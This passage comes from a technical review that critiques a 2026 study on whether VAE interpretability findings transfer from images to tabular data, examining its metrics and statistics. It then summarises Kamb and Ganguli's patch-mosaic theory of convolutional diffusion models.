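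The published reconstruction errors also raise doubts about which units the 2026 study used. It describes the dSprites pixels as unscaled zeros and ones. Guessing 0.5 for every such pixel gives a mean squared error of 0.25, yet three of the five architectures have errors between 0.254 and 0.271. Most columns of Adult Income are indicators that equal 0 or 1, for which predicting the column average gives an error of at most 0.25, but the β-VAE's error there is 0.951. Both results make sense if the researchers standardised every input, including pixels and indicators, because predicting the average then gives an error of 1. The units would then match better, but rare values would weigh heavily. For an indicator that equals 1 in one row out of a hundred, switching from 0 to 1 is a change of ten standard deviations.

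Dividing CES by the average absolute difference between two random examples from the same dataset makes it unitless. A value of 0.2 then means that moving the dimension changes the output a fifth as much as swapping one example for another, whether the examples are pictures or rows. The divisor should be computed from the data, because a collapsed model's reconstructions all look alike and would make it too small.

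### Intervention specificity

Specificity is high when moving a latent dimension changes only a few outputs. The effect on each output, divided by the total effect, gives shares pⱼ that add up to 1. The 2025 study takes the inverse of their entropy:

Specificity = 1/H, where H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Entropy reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n outputs change equally. The lowest possible specificity is therefore 1/ln n, which depends on the size of the input. The last column of the table gives an alternative score, 1 − H/ln n, for an effect spread evenly over half of the outputs.

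| Dataset | Outputs | Lowest possible 1/H | 1 − H/ln n, effect on half the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine Quality | 11 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Credit Default | 23 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Bank Marketing | about 50 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Adult Income | about 100 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| dSprites | 4,096 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

A latent dimension that changes every property of a wine equally scores 0.42. A dimension on dSprites would have to affect only about 11 of the 4,096 pixels to reach the same score.

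The 2025 values fit this formula. An effect spread evenly over exp(H) outputs would have entropy H. The standard VAE's specificity of 0.191 on dSprites corresponds to about 190 pixels, which is reasonable for changes to a small shape. On CelebA, a specificity of 0.115 corresponds to about 6,000 of the 12,288 colour values.

The 2026 values cannot come from this formula. For dSprites they range from 0.039 to 0.047, well below the minimum of 0.12, and using base-2 logarithms lowers that minimum only to 0.083. With natural logarithms, a specificity of 0.047 would require more than a billion outputs. The averages for tables, from 0.038 to 0.053, are also too low for the formula. Roy and colleagues must have used another definition in 2026, which they don't state. The score 1 − H/ln n would fit, and would mean that a typical intervention affects the equivalent of nearly 3,000 dSprites pixels,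 but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this. The uncertainty matters because Roy and colleagues recommend specificity in the 2026 study as the criterion for choosing an architecture for tables.

The alternative score only partly fixes the problem. It is 0 for an even effect and 1 for an effect on a single output, whatever the size of the input, but between those values it still depends on n, as the table shows. The share of outputs affected, e^H/n, is one half in every dataset when the effect is spread evenly over half the outputs, but it differs between datasets when only one output changes. A researcher comparing modalities could report both measures.

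Categorical columns need separate treatment. When a decoder changes "married" to "divorced", it changes two indicator columns, while a change in age affects only one. Summing the effects on all indicators for the same question before computing the entropy prevents the encoding from lowering the score.

### Modularity and feature-group disentanglement

The 2025 study computed modularity from correlations between the model's responses to different generative factors. The 2026 study used an entropy instead, so the range of image scores from 2025 is not a baseline for the 2026 scores on tables.

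In the 2026 version, the researcher divides the inputs into G feature groups, such as demographics and employment, perturbs one group at a time, and records how far each latent dimension moves. Let Rᵢₖ be the average response of dimension i to group k, and Pᵢₖ the share of that dimension's total response that group k causes. Each dimension then has a specialisation score

qᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ)/ln G

which is 1 if the dimension responds to a single group and 0 if it responds to all of them equally. Roy and colleagues build two measures from it, modularity and Feature-Group Disentanglement (FGD):

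- Modularity = (1/D) Σᵢ qᵢ
- FGD = Σᵢ wᵢqᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = Σₖ Rᵢₖ

where D is the number of latent dimensions. Modularity is thus the plain average of the scores, and FGD is the average weighted by how strongly each dimension responds. If one dimension has a weight of 9 and a score of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a score of 0, modularity is 0.5 and FGD is 0.9. When all dimensions respond equally strongly, the two measures are identical. A model that does well on both has therefore passed one test, and agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

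FGD is safer than modularity when dimensions have collapsed, because modularity counts a nearly inactive dimension as much as any other, even though tiny numerical differences can make its qᵢ high or low. A more basic flaw in both measures is that they equal 1 if all ten latent dimensions respond only to demographics, although the feature groups do not act on different dimensions. A group with many columns could produce nearly the same pattern simply because perturbing it changes the input more.

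Roy and colleagues introduced FGD as an adaptation of DCI to tables. They state that it reduces to the completeness component of DCI when each group consists of one independent feature, but its formula has the form of the disentanglement component. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) defined disentanglement using the entropy over factors for each latent dimension, with a weighting that discounts dead dimensions. They defined completeness using the entropy over latent dimensions for each factor. Like disentanglement, FGD computes an entropy for each latent dimension, but over groups instead of factors, and it discounts dimensions that respond weakly. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) gives "modularity" as another name for the disentanglement component.

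The mix-up probably comes from the layout of the matrix. *DCI-ES* (2022) restates the definition of completeness, which uses the columns of a matrix with a row for each latent dimension and a column for each factor. The 2026 study also uses columns, but its matrix is transposed, with a column for each latent dimension.

These measures can give different scores for the same model. Suppose a model has four latent dimensions. Two encode only shape and two encode only position, with equal strength within each pair. Disentanglement is 1 because no dimension mixes the factors. Completeness is 1 − ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5 because each factor occupies two dimensions. FGD would give 1.

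Even with the right label, FGD would not equal DCI, because the two start from different matrices. *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) describes DCI and similar scores as single numbers computed from a matrix that relates factors to latent dimensions. For DCI, Eastwood and Williams trained regressors to predict each factor from the latent values and recorded how much each dimension contributed. For FGD, Roy and colleagues perturbed inputs and recorded how the encoder responded.

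The choice of regressor can change which model scores higher for disentanglement. Eastwood and Williams trained models on pictures of a teapot that varied in pose and colour, and computed the scores with two kinds of regressor. With a linear regressor, the standard VAE scored 0.67 and the β-VAE scored 0.66. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, they scored 0.86 and 0.90. Replacing regressors with perturbations is a larger change than switching from one regressor to another.

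Roy and colleagues claim that FGD gives the same values as DCI on dSprites, but their own condition does not hold there. They divide the 4,096 pixels into five groups by assigning each pixel to the factor that causes the most variation in it. However, a pixel near the edge of a shape depends on the shape's position, size and rotation at once, so perturbing the "rotation" pixels is not the same as rotating the shape. For images with known factors, researchers can change the factor itself, as the 2025 study did, and compute DCI with regressors. Where a table has no known factors, FGD can measure how the model treats chosen groups of columns, but researchers should report it under its own name and use the same kind of perturbation in the image measure they compare it with.

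### The random-grouping control

Modularity and FGD depend on how the inputs are grouped, so Roy and colleagues recalculated both with ten random regroupings per model, keeping the group sizes the same. If the hand-chosen groups correspond to something in the model, they should score higher than random ones. Averaged over all models, modularity was 0.099 for the hand-chosen groups and 0.080 for random ones, so most of the score doesn't depend on which inputs are grouped together.

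Suppose six columns are grouped into three pairs, and a latent dimension responds equally to both columns of one pair and to nothing else. Its specialisation score is 1. If the columns are regrouped at random, those two land in the same pair with probability 1/5, and the score is still 1. Otherwise they land in different pairs and the score is 1 − ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.37. The average score under random regrouping is about 0.50, so the original pairing scores about 0.50 higher. This difference reflects the model's treatment of the two columns as a unit.

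A dimension that responds to only one column scores 1 under every grouping, so its gap is zero even though it is as specialised as a dimension can be. The control therefore tests whether columns in the same group act together, and a small gap does not show that the model lacks modular circuits.

The random score is also the raw score to expect by chance, and it differs between modalities. Randomly splitting 4,096 pixels into five equal groups gives each group a similar share of whatever a dimension responds to, so the score is close to 0. With 11 columns in three groups, the shares are uneven by chance alone, so comparing raw modularity tends to favour small tables. A fairer comparison reports how far the score for the chosen groups exceeds the random average for each dataset, for instance as (M − M₀)/(1 − M₀), where M is the score for the chosen groups and M₀ is the random average.

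Shuffling individual inputs can make the control too easy to beat. It breaks up connected regions of pixels and separates the indicators for one question, so the chosen groups may do better than the control merely because neighbouring pixels, or answers to the same question, are related. A stricter control would move whole patches of pixels and keep each question's indicators together.

### Causal mediation

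Mediation analysis asks how much of an effect passes through a given part of the network. The 2026 study perturbs a feature group and measures how far the latent means move, which is the total effect TE. It then repeats the perturbation while holding one encoder layer at the activations it had for the unperturbed input, and measures the remaining effect RE. The mediation ratio is

MR = (TE − RE)/TE

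In a purely sequential encoder, each layer receives only the output of the layer before. Holding a layer at its original activations gives every later layer the same input as before the perturbation, so the latent means return to their original values. RE is therefore 0 and MR is 1 for every layer, on any data, even in an untrained network. Roy and colleagues found ratios close to 1 everywhere, including on dSprites, and correctly attributed this to the architecture. Agreement between images and tables on this measure is therefore not evidence that findings transfer between them.

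Activation patching has the same limitation when it replaces a whole layer with activations from another input. The later layers then compute exactly what they would for that other input, so the effect must be the same whichever layer is patched. Roy and colleagues report nearly the same effect at every layer, with a slight upward trend for some architectures on dSprites, which they explain by nonlinear compression. Compression cannot produce such a trend if the patch covers the whole layer and the encoder is deterministic, so the trend probably comes from a detail of the implementation.

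They also suggest that the 2025 study could distinguish between layers because convolutional encoders let some information bypass the sequence, but that study's encoder had no bypass either. The earlier study must have used a different measure, because some of its average mediation strengths exceed 500, which is impossible for a ratio between 0 and 1.

To learn something from mediation, a researcher has to hold only part of a layer fixed, or study a network with parallel paths. Suppose a perturbation changes a latent value by 3 through one path and by 1 through another. The total effect is 4, and the paths' ratios are 0.75 and 0.25. If the second path instead contributes −1, the total effect is 2. Holding that path fixed leaves an effect of 3, so its ratio is (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5.

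The 2026 study sets such negative ratios to 0, which would hide that the paths oppose each other. It also counts how often ratios fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and interprets the count as a sign of nonlinear interaction. But the count can be positive without any nonlinearity, since the example is entirely linear, and in a sequential network it is 0 however nonlinear the layers are. Reporting the raw ratios avoids both problems. Because the image and table networks differ in width, the researcher should also hold the same proportion of units fixed in both.

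### Inspection by eye and by annotation

When Eastwood and Williams proposed their scores, looking at the pictures was still the standard way to evaluate disentanglement. In a row of 3DShapes reconstructions, for example, anyone can see that one latent dimension changes the colour of the wall. The five people who checked the edits for Basu and colleagues could also see whether a painting still had the intended style.

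In other kinds of data, inspection alone does not show what a change means. If moving a latent dimension replaces one amino acid with another at position 40 of a protein, a reader cannot tell from the sequence whether the protein still folds or binds its target. Someone has to consult annotations of that position, run a structure prediction or test the protein in a laboratory. A changed table row is easier to read but no easier to judge. If a decoder raises a bank customer's bills for three months in a row, a reader needs to know about lending to tell whether the result corresponds to a recognisable kind of customer or to an implausible mixture of traits.

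Annotations make a systematic test possible without pictures. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes how to apply the logic of DCI wherever someone has labelled the concepts, by training probes to predict those concepts from a model's features and computing disentanglement and completeness from the importance of each feature. But such a test can detect only the labelled concepts. A person looking at pictures may notice that a dimension controls the length of a shadow, even if nobody labelled shadows.

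An image model may seem more interpretable than a table model because more people can recognise what its dimensions do. To compare them fairly, a researcher can first apply the same labelled test to both. The researcher can then add human judgement with a blind test, in which people read a proposed description of a latent dimension, see two edited examples, and pick the one made by changing that dimension. Random guessing would give 50% correct answers for both pictures and table rows, but the people judging the rows need to know the subject.

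## The image-to-table experiment and how far its results hold

In a March 2026 preprint, Roy and colleagues asked whether VAEs trained on tables form circuits like those in image VAEs, and whether the β-VAE's capacity bottleneck depends on the kind of data. They also looked for the measures that best distinguish architectures and for measures that predict how useful a model's latent values are for classification. Their results are much weaker evidence against transfer than the paper's subtitle suggests.

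### Five datasets and 75 models

The experiment covers five types of VAE (the standard VAE, the β-VAE with β = 4, the β-TC-VAE, FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-II), five datasets and three random seeds, for a total of 75 runs. The abstract's figure of 75 runs per architecture is wrong; the correct number is 15. In 2025 the β-TC-VAE was identical to the standard VAE, but it now has a weight of 6 on the part of the KL term that penalises dependence between latent dimensions.

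| Dataset | Training examples | Inputs | Feature groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 31,655 | about 100 | Demographics, education, employment, financial |
| Credit Default | 21,000 | 23 | Credit, payment status, bills, payments |
| Bank Marketing | 28,831 | about 50 | Client, campaign, economic |
| Wine Quality | 4,547 | 11 | Acidity, sulfur, composition |
| dSprites | 49,000 | 4,096 | Shape, scale, rotation, horizontal position, vertical position |

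All the networks are fully connected, with three hidden layers in the encoder, a decoder that mirrors it, and ten latent dimensions, but the models still differ between datasets. Ten latent dimensions are almost as many as the 11 columns of Wine Quality but very few for the 4,096 pixels of a dSprites image. The first layer has 2,816 weights for Wine Quality and about 2.1 million for dSprites. The dSprites models were also trained on only about 7% of the 737,280 available images.

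Each architecture uses the same penalty setting for all five datasets. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the β-VAE's behaviour on tables may be specific to β = 4 and suggest trying values from 1.5 to 8.

### Causal effect strength and reconstruction error

These averages come from the published results. The first number in each cell is the average over the four tables, and the second is for dSprites.

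| Architecture | Reconstruction error | CES | Modularity | FGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 0.345 / 0.246 | 0.135 / 0.168 | 0.087 / 0.167 | 0.127 / 0.199 |
| β-VAE | 0.783 / 0.260 | 0.043 / 0.133 | 0.132 / 0.087 | 0.194 / 0.114 |
| β-TC-VAE | 0.547 / 0.271 | 0.088 / 0.124 | 0.096 / 0.144 | 0.184 / 0.176 |
| FactorVAE | 0.369 / 0.245 | 0.132 / 0.156 | 0.066 / 0.126 | 0.097 / 0.128 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.274 / 0.254 | 0.167 / 0.168 | 0.081 / 0.102 | 0.080 / 0.105 |
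| Average | 0.464 / 0.255 | 0.113 / 0.150 | 0.092 / 0.125 | 0.136 / 0.144 |

Moving a latent dimension changes the output less in the table models (0.113) than in the dSprites models (0.150). But the results vary greatly between tables. The standard VAE's CES is 0.078 on Adult Income, 0.130 on Bank Marketing, 0.160 on Credit Default and 0.173 on Wine Quality. Its CES on dSprites, 0.168, is within that range.

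CES also falls as reconstruction error rises. Their correlation across the 75 models is −0.886, so error accounts for about 78% of the variation in CES. A simple case shows why we would expect this link. Suppose an output has variance 1 and the decoder predicts it as w times a latent value that also has variance 1. The prediction captures w² of the variance and leaves an error of 1 − w². A sweep from −3 to 3 moves the latent value by 1.5 on average, so it changes the output by 1.5w. Lowering w from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the error from 0.19 to 0.91 and reduces the effect from 1.35 to 0.45, so in this case a poor reconstruction cannot go with a strong causal effect.

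The link between error and CES is weaker with more latent dimensions. An output that depends on one dimension with w = 0.8 has an error of 0.36, as does one that depends on two independent dimensions with w = 0.57 each. The effect averaged over two dimensions is 0.60 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. At a given error, CES is therefore higher when more dimensions contribute to reconstructing each output.

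Roy and colleagues argue that reconstruction error is not a confound, despite its correlation with CES. In their account, it is a step in the mechanism: a strong KL penalty limits what the latent dimensions can carry, which makes reconstruction poor, and poor reconstruction lowers CES. They point out that on Credit Default, DIP-VAE-II has a higher CES than the standard VAE and FactorVAE, although all three have similar errors. On dSprites, too, CES varies while the errors are close together. They add that the architectures keep their order after the part of CES that error predicts is removed, though the differences shrink. They give no figures for this check.

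Their reply is reasonable as an account of what a higher β does to a model. On dSprites, the β-VAE's error is only 6% higher than the standard VAE's, but its CES is 21% lower, so error alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Whether tables lead to weaker circuits than images is a different question, and answering it requires models that reconstruct both equally well. Three architectures have nearly the same error on Credit Default and dSprites:

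| Architecture | Error, Credit Default | Error, dSprites | CES, Credit Default | CES, dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.160 | 0.168 |
| FactorVAE | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.157 | 0.156 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.259 | 0.254 | 0.183 | 0.168 |

The average CES is 0.167 on Credit Default and 0.164 on dSprites, so the gap disappears. The result is similar when averaged over all four tables. A straight line fitted to the five architectures' average reconstruction errors and CES values on tables predicts a CES of about 0.16 at the dSprites models' average error, close to their actual average of 0.150. The lower CES on tables is therefore about what one would expect from models that reconstruct less well, and there is no clear additional effect of modality.

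This check is limited because only one table has errors that match those on dSprites. Credit Default may also be easier to model than a table with as many categories as Adult Income, on which the β-VAE collapses almost completely.

The calibrated sweep probably did not cause the low scores. For each latent dimension, Roy and colleagues scale the sweep by either the spread of the means over the dataset or the typical σ for a single input, whichever is larger. Training keeps a dimension's overall spread near 1, so the larger value should be at least about 0.7, and the new sweep should be at most about 30% narrower than the old one.

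### The scale of the dSprites pixels

The comparison at equal error only makes sense if errors on the two datasets have the same units, so the doubt about whether Roy and colleagues rescaled the dSprites pixels matters here too. If they didn't, the published errors of 0.245 to 0.271 would mean that all five architectures did worse than a model that always outputs a black image. That model's error would usually be much lower, for example 0.1 if a white shape covers a tenth of the picture.

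The CES values are just as hard to explain on the original scale. Two pictures that each contain a shape covering a tenth of the area differ in at most a fifth of their pixels, so the average change per pixel cannot exceed 0.2. The standard VAE's CES is 0.168, averaged over all ten dimensions and over both small and large moves. To produce that average, almost every move would have to shift the shape completely away from its old position.

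If the pixels were standardised, both the errors and these CES values would be plausible. The dSprites models would then reproduce about 75% of the variance, and so would the three matched models on Credit Default. The paper doesn't make clear whether the pixels were standardised. If they were unscaled, the dSprites models failed to learn their data, and we could learn nothing about working image models from a comparison with them.

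### Modularity

Average modularity is 0.092 on tables and 0.125 on dSprites, which makes it 26% lower on tables. The abstract gives the difference as about 50%, but that fits only the standard VAE and FactorVAE, whose modularity is 48% lower on tables. Modularity is 33% lower for the β-TC-VAE and 21% lower for DIP-VAE-II, while the β-VAE is 52% more modular on tables.

Roy and colleagues attribute the exception to the β-VAE's collapse, which they think forced the few remaining active dimensions into narrow roles. Dead dimensions can also inflate modularity, but they hardly affect FGD, and the β-VAE has the highest FGD on tables too. The high FGD supports their explanation where some dimensions are still active. It doesn't support it on Adult Income, where none of the β-VAE's dimensions has much effect on the output, because the weights in FGD only compare the dimensions with each other.

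The table and dSprites models have almost the same FGD, at 0.136 and 0.144. Since FGD and modularity differ only in their weighting, most of the modularity gap must come from dimensions that respond weakly. The dimensions that respond strongly are about as specialised in the table models as in the dSprites models.

Across all 75 models, the hand-chosen groups scored only 0.019 higher in modularity than the random groups used as a control. The difference between dSprites and the tables is larger, 0.033, so it may come mostly from properties unrelated to the groups' meaning. Roy and colleagues do not report random scores for the two modalities separately, but they state that the hand-chosen groups scored higher on every dataset. Together with the overall random average of 0.080, this puts the random score between about 0.069 and 0.092 for the tables and between about 0.030 and 0.125 for dSprites.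 Choosing meaningful groups could therefore add between nothing and 0.024 on tables and between nothing and 0.095 on dSprites, and a larger gain on one implies a smaller gain on the other. Either modality could have the stronger link between circuits and meaningful groups.

Another problem is that Roy and colleagues' perturbations produced inputs that do not occur in the data. They added 0.5, 1 or 2 standard deviations to every input in a group at once. In a census record, this raises the values for both "married" and "divorced". In a picture, it brightens a set of pixels without moving or turning the shape. The perturbed pictures and records may be unrealistic to different degrees. Heimersheim and Nanda's caution about the inputs used for patching also applies here.

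Layer-by-layer patching and mediation add little to the comparison, because the encoders are purely sequential. Roy and colleagues also introduce a "path-specific" version of patching, in which a layer's direct contribution is its patching effect minus that of the next layer. If all three encoder layers have an effect of 2, their direct contributions are 0, 0 and 2, so the method attributes the whole effect to the last layer, whatever the data. Roy and colleagues prove that the contributions add up to the total, which is true of any series of successive differences.

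Patching had the least effect in β-VAEs, but this is another symptom of the same collapse. When a β-VAE's encoder returns almost the same latent means for every input, replacing one input's activations with another's can hardly change those means. The patching results therefore do not independently confirm the CES ranking, although the paper treats them as if they do.

### What the significance tests compare

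Roy and colleagues compared every pair of architectures on five measures, for a total of 50 tests. Each test used 15 pairs of models, one for each combination of dataset and seed. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether positive or negative ones dominate. After they corrected for the number of tests, 11 differences were significant, nine of them in CES.

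None of these tests compares images with tables, and the design could not support a convincing comparison because it has only one image dataset, dSprites. If the kind of data made no difference, dSprites would still have a one-in-five chance of scoring highest among the five datasets. More seeds would not help, because they would only repeat the training on the same five.

The choice of dSprites also matters, because the 2025 results showed that image datasets differ widely. Roy and colleagues accept this and recommend treating their conclusions about images as "dSprites-domain" conclusions until someone repeats the comparison with other image datasets.

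The tests provide some evidence about transfer, and it points against the paper's title. Seven of the nine differences in CES have an adjusted p-value of 0.003. This is the smallest value possible with 15 pairs (2/2¹⁵, or about 0.00006, before correction for 50 tests), and a comparison reaches it only if the difference has the same sign in all 15 pairs. The standard VAE therefore had a higher CES than the β-VAE with every seed on every table and on dSprites, and six other comparisons were equally consistent.

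The ranking by average CES is almost the same for tables and images. On tables, the order from first to last is DIP-VAE-II, standard VAE, FactorVAE, β-TC-VAE, β-VAE. On dSprites, DIP-VAE-II and the standard VAE tie for first place and the last two swap. Most of the order therefore transfers, although Roy and colleagues cite these changes as evidence that findings do not transfer straightforwardly. The ranking by modularity changes much more, with the β-VAE last on dSprites and first on tables.

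The p-values overstate the evidence because three models of the same architecture trained on the same table are counted as independent tests of how that architecture behaves on new data. If the researchers averaged the seeds and compared five datasets, the smallest possible p-value would be 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so no difference could be significant even before the correction. Pooling also assumes that an architecture has the same effect on every dataset, which Roy and colleagues concede appears to be incorrect.

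For the same reason, one of their arguments about reconstruction error fails. They attribute nine of the 11 significant results to CES differences on dSprites, where the errors are similar, but those results come from all five datasets together. With only the three dSprites pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25.

### An image finding the study left aside

None of the four research questions in 2026 concerns the trade-off between causal effects and disentanglement from Roy and colleagues' 2025 study. The published averages allow a rough check across the five architectures, using either FGD or the mutual information gap as the measure of disentanglement:

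| Correlation with CES | Tables | dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| FGD | −0.94 | −0.04 |
| Mutual information gap | 0.12 | −0.78 |

Measured by FGD, the trade-off appears on tables but not on dSprites, the dataset on which the 2025 study found it. The mutual information gap shows the opposite pattern. Each correlation uses only five data points, and neither measure is DCI, so it is still unclear whether the trade-off holds for tables.

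### Specificity and classification

Roy and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, on the latent values and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the 75 models, those with higher intervention specificity tended to have classifiers with higher AUC (correlation 0.460, p < 0.001) but lower robustness (correlation −0.542). Roy and colleagues conclude that focused latent dimensions are useful but fragile, and advise practitioners to choose architectures for tables by specificity.

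Pooling the datasets makes this result hard to interpret, because both quantities depend on the dataset. Some labels are easier to predict than others, whatever the model, and specificity may depend on the number of outputs. Suppose three models on one table have specificities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 and AUCs of 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76. On a second table, three models have specificities of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08 and AUCs of 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90. Within each table, higher specificity goes with lower AUC, but across all six models the correlation is 0.88. Choosing the model with the highest specificity would then give the lowest AUC on each table.

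For a single architecture, the published standard deviation of specificity is 0.021 to 0.026 across the table runs but at most 0.002 across seeds on dSprites. If seeds matter as little on tables, most of the variation comes from differences between the tables. This variation is also larger than the differences between architectures, whose average specificity on tables ranges only from 0.038 to 0.053. The correlation of 0.46 may therefore reflect differences between the five datasets more than differences between the 75 models, and with only five observations it would be far from significant.

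The researchers could separate these explanations by computing the correlation within each dataset. They report 20 correlations between circuit measures and downstream results, apparently without the correction for multiple tests that they applied to the architecture comparisons. The weaker ones, such as the correlation of −0.282 between CES and accuracy (p = 0.014), would not remain significant after a strict correction, even if all 75 models were independent.

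Another of the 20 correlations links higher CES to a larger demographic parity gap, the difference between groups of people in how often a classifier predicts the positive outcome. Roy and colleagues report this correlation across all 75 models, even though the wines and drawn shapes in the data have no demographic groups. They describe the measure as an exploratory proxy and call for proper fairness tests.

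### Claims that conflict with the published numbers

Several statements in the paper do not match its own results:

| Claim | Results |
|---|---|
| The β-VAE is the worst architecture on tables by every measure. | It has the highest error and the lowest CES, but also the highest modularity (0.132) and FGD (0.194). |
| The β-VAE has the best disentanglement on dSprites. | It has the largest mutual information gap there, but the lowest modularity and the second-lowest FGD. |
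| FGD shows no significant difference between architectures. | The β-TC-VAE and DIP-VAE-II differ significantly in FGD (adjusted p = 0.025). |
| Modularity, FGD and the mutual information gap account for 21 comparisons. | Three measures and ten pairs of architectures make 30. |
| The significant differences are all large, with an effect size above 0.8. | Three of the 11 are smaller, at 0.77, 0.72 and 0.59. |

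The practical advice is inconsistent too. Roy and colleagues tell practitioners to avoid the β-VAE on mixed tables, to prefer DIP-VAE-II or the standard VAE, and to choose by specificity. But on tables the β-VAE has an average specificity of 0.048 and DIP-VAE-II has 0.042, so choosing by specificity would favor the β-VAE over DIP-VAE-II.

DIP-VAE-II's reconstructions are better evidence in its favor, since they had the lowest error on every table except Credit Default. Even with these problems, it is sound advice to test an architecture on the target data before relying on image benchmarks.

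### Revisions, code and replication

The study first appeared on 22 March 2026 under the title *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Transfer Across Data Modalities?* Roy, Misra and colleagues later changed the title to a claim that image-domain interpretability fails on tabular data. The abstract stayed the same, including its 50% figure, and they still call the answer "nuanced" in the conclusion.

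The researchers promise to release code and trained models when the paper is published. As of October 2026, neither appears to be public, and there is no sign of a peer-reviewed version or an independent replication. The code would show how they scaled the pixels and which formula they used for specificity. With the trained models, anyone could compute the missing random-grouping scores for each dataset.

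Other researchers are working on interpretable VAEs for tables. *Structural Equation–VAE* (2025), for example, combines a VAE with structural equation modelling, a statistical method for relating measured variables to hidden ones. It proposes a new model, with public software, but does not test whether circuits found in image VAEs also form in VAEs trained on tables.

The image results used for comparison have changed as well. *Causal Intervention Framework for Variational Auto Encoder Mechanistic Interpretability*, an earlier account of the 2025 framework, covered three architectures. FactorVAE had the highest disentanglement score (0.084) and the highest average CES (4.59), followed by the standard VAE (0.064 and 3.99) and the β-VAE (0.051 and 3.43). The more disentangled architectures therefore also had larger causal effects. In the expanded study, the β-VAE was the most disentangled architecture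 on dSprites, and there was a trade-off between the two measures.

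## Checking whether the finding depends on spatial locality

If VAEs trained on images do form different circuits from VAEs trained on tables, one possible reason is that most table columns, unlike pixels, have no spatial neighbours. Anyone applying an image finding to tables therefore needs to know whether it depends on neighbouring pixels.

Locality can be a property of the data or of the model. Data is local when nearby pixels depend on each other more than distant ones do. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) describes this as a common structure in real data. A model is local when each output depends only on nearby inputs. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) define this second kind in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. Under their definition, a model that takes an image and returns a value for every pixel position is local if, for every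 image, its output at each position depends only on the pixels in a small neighbourhood of that position.

They also define translation equivariance. If U shifts an image by some number of pixels, a model is equivariant when

M(Ux) = U M(x)

for every shift. Moving the picture three pixels to the left then moves the output three pixels to the left and changes nothing else. The matching property of the data is that a pattern is about as likely to occur in one place as in another. This is roughly true of leaves in landscape photographs and false of eyes in centred portraits.

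A convolutional network has both properties from the start, because it applies the same small filters everywhere. A fully connected network starts with neither, but it may learn to behave locally if that helps it fit the data. A model can therefore be local because of its architecture or because of the statistics of its data. An effect of convolutional filters will not appear in a fully connected model of bank records, but an effect of correlated inputs might, if the columns are correlated in a similar way.

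### From the ideal denoiser to patch mosaics

Kamb and Ganguli's theory addresses a puzzle about diffusion models, which generate new images although a perfect solution to their training problem would only copy old ones. Suppose a model receives a noisy image y, made by adding random noise with standard deviation σ to one of the training images x₁, x₂ and so on. (Real diffusion models also rescale the image, which does not affect the argument.) The guess with the lowest expected squared error is a weighted average of the training images:

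x̂(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The closer a training image is to y, the larger its weight. Suppose there are only two training images, one all white and one all black, and the squared distance from y is 3 to the white image and 4 to the black one. At σ = 1, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, so the guess is a light grey. At σ = 0.3, they are 0.996 and 0.004. As the noise falls, the average approaches the nearest training image. Each step towards the white image also increases that image's weight at the next step. A model that computed these averages exactly would therefore always end on one of its training images.

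Kamb and Ganguli then ask what the best denoiser would be if it had to obey the constraints of a convolutional network. They solve this problem for each constraint separately and for both together:

- With equivariance alone, the best denoiser is the ideal one for a larger dataset that contains every shifted copy of every training image. It can generate a training image in a new position but nothing else.
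- With locality alone, each pixel computes its own weights by comparing the patch around it with the patches at the same position in the training images. Distant pixels can settle on different training images, so the result can combine one person's eyes with another's chin.
- With both constraints, each pixel compares its patch with training patches from every position. A patch from the corner of one image can end up in the middle of the new one.

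Kamb and Ganguli call the results patch mosaics. They prove that if the process converges, each pixel in the finished image equals the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. With one black training image, one white one and 3×3-pixel patches, every pixel must have the majority colour of its patch. A picture with a white left half and a black right half meets this condition, because a pixel at the border shares its colour with six of the nine pixels in its patch. A single white pixel on black does not, and neither does a white square, because only four of the nine pixels in the patch around each corner are white. Many other patterns are allowed, so these two training images can produce a very large number of new ones.

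Convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros, which lets them detect where a pixel near the edge is. The theory accounts for this by matching edge patches only with other edge patches. It also varies the patch size during denoising, because in trained networks each pixel depends on a wide area when the noise is strong and on a 3×3 area in the last steps. Kamb and Ganguli could not derive these sizes, so they measured which patch size best fitted the trained network at each step and used it in the theory.

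Models trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, sometimes draw trousers with three legs because of the small patches used late in the process. These patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture can become a leg without information about how many legs there already are. The theory produces the same errors from the same starting noise.

### Agreement with trained networks

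To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave it and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two resulting images pixel by pixel. They trained two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a U-Net. Each of the ResNet's outputs can depend on at most 17×17 pixels, while the U-Net's outputs can depend on the whole 32×32 image. The table gives the median r² over 100 images, where 1 is perfect agreement.

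| Dataset | Network | Patches from any position | Patches from the same position | Ideal denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| FashionMNIST | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
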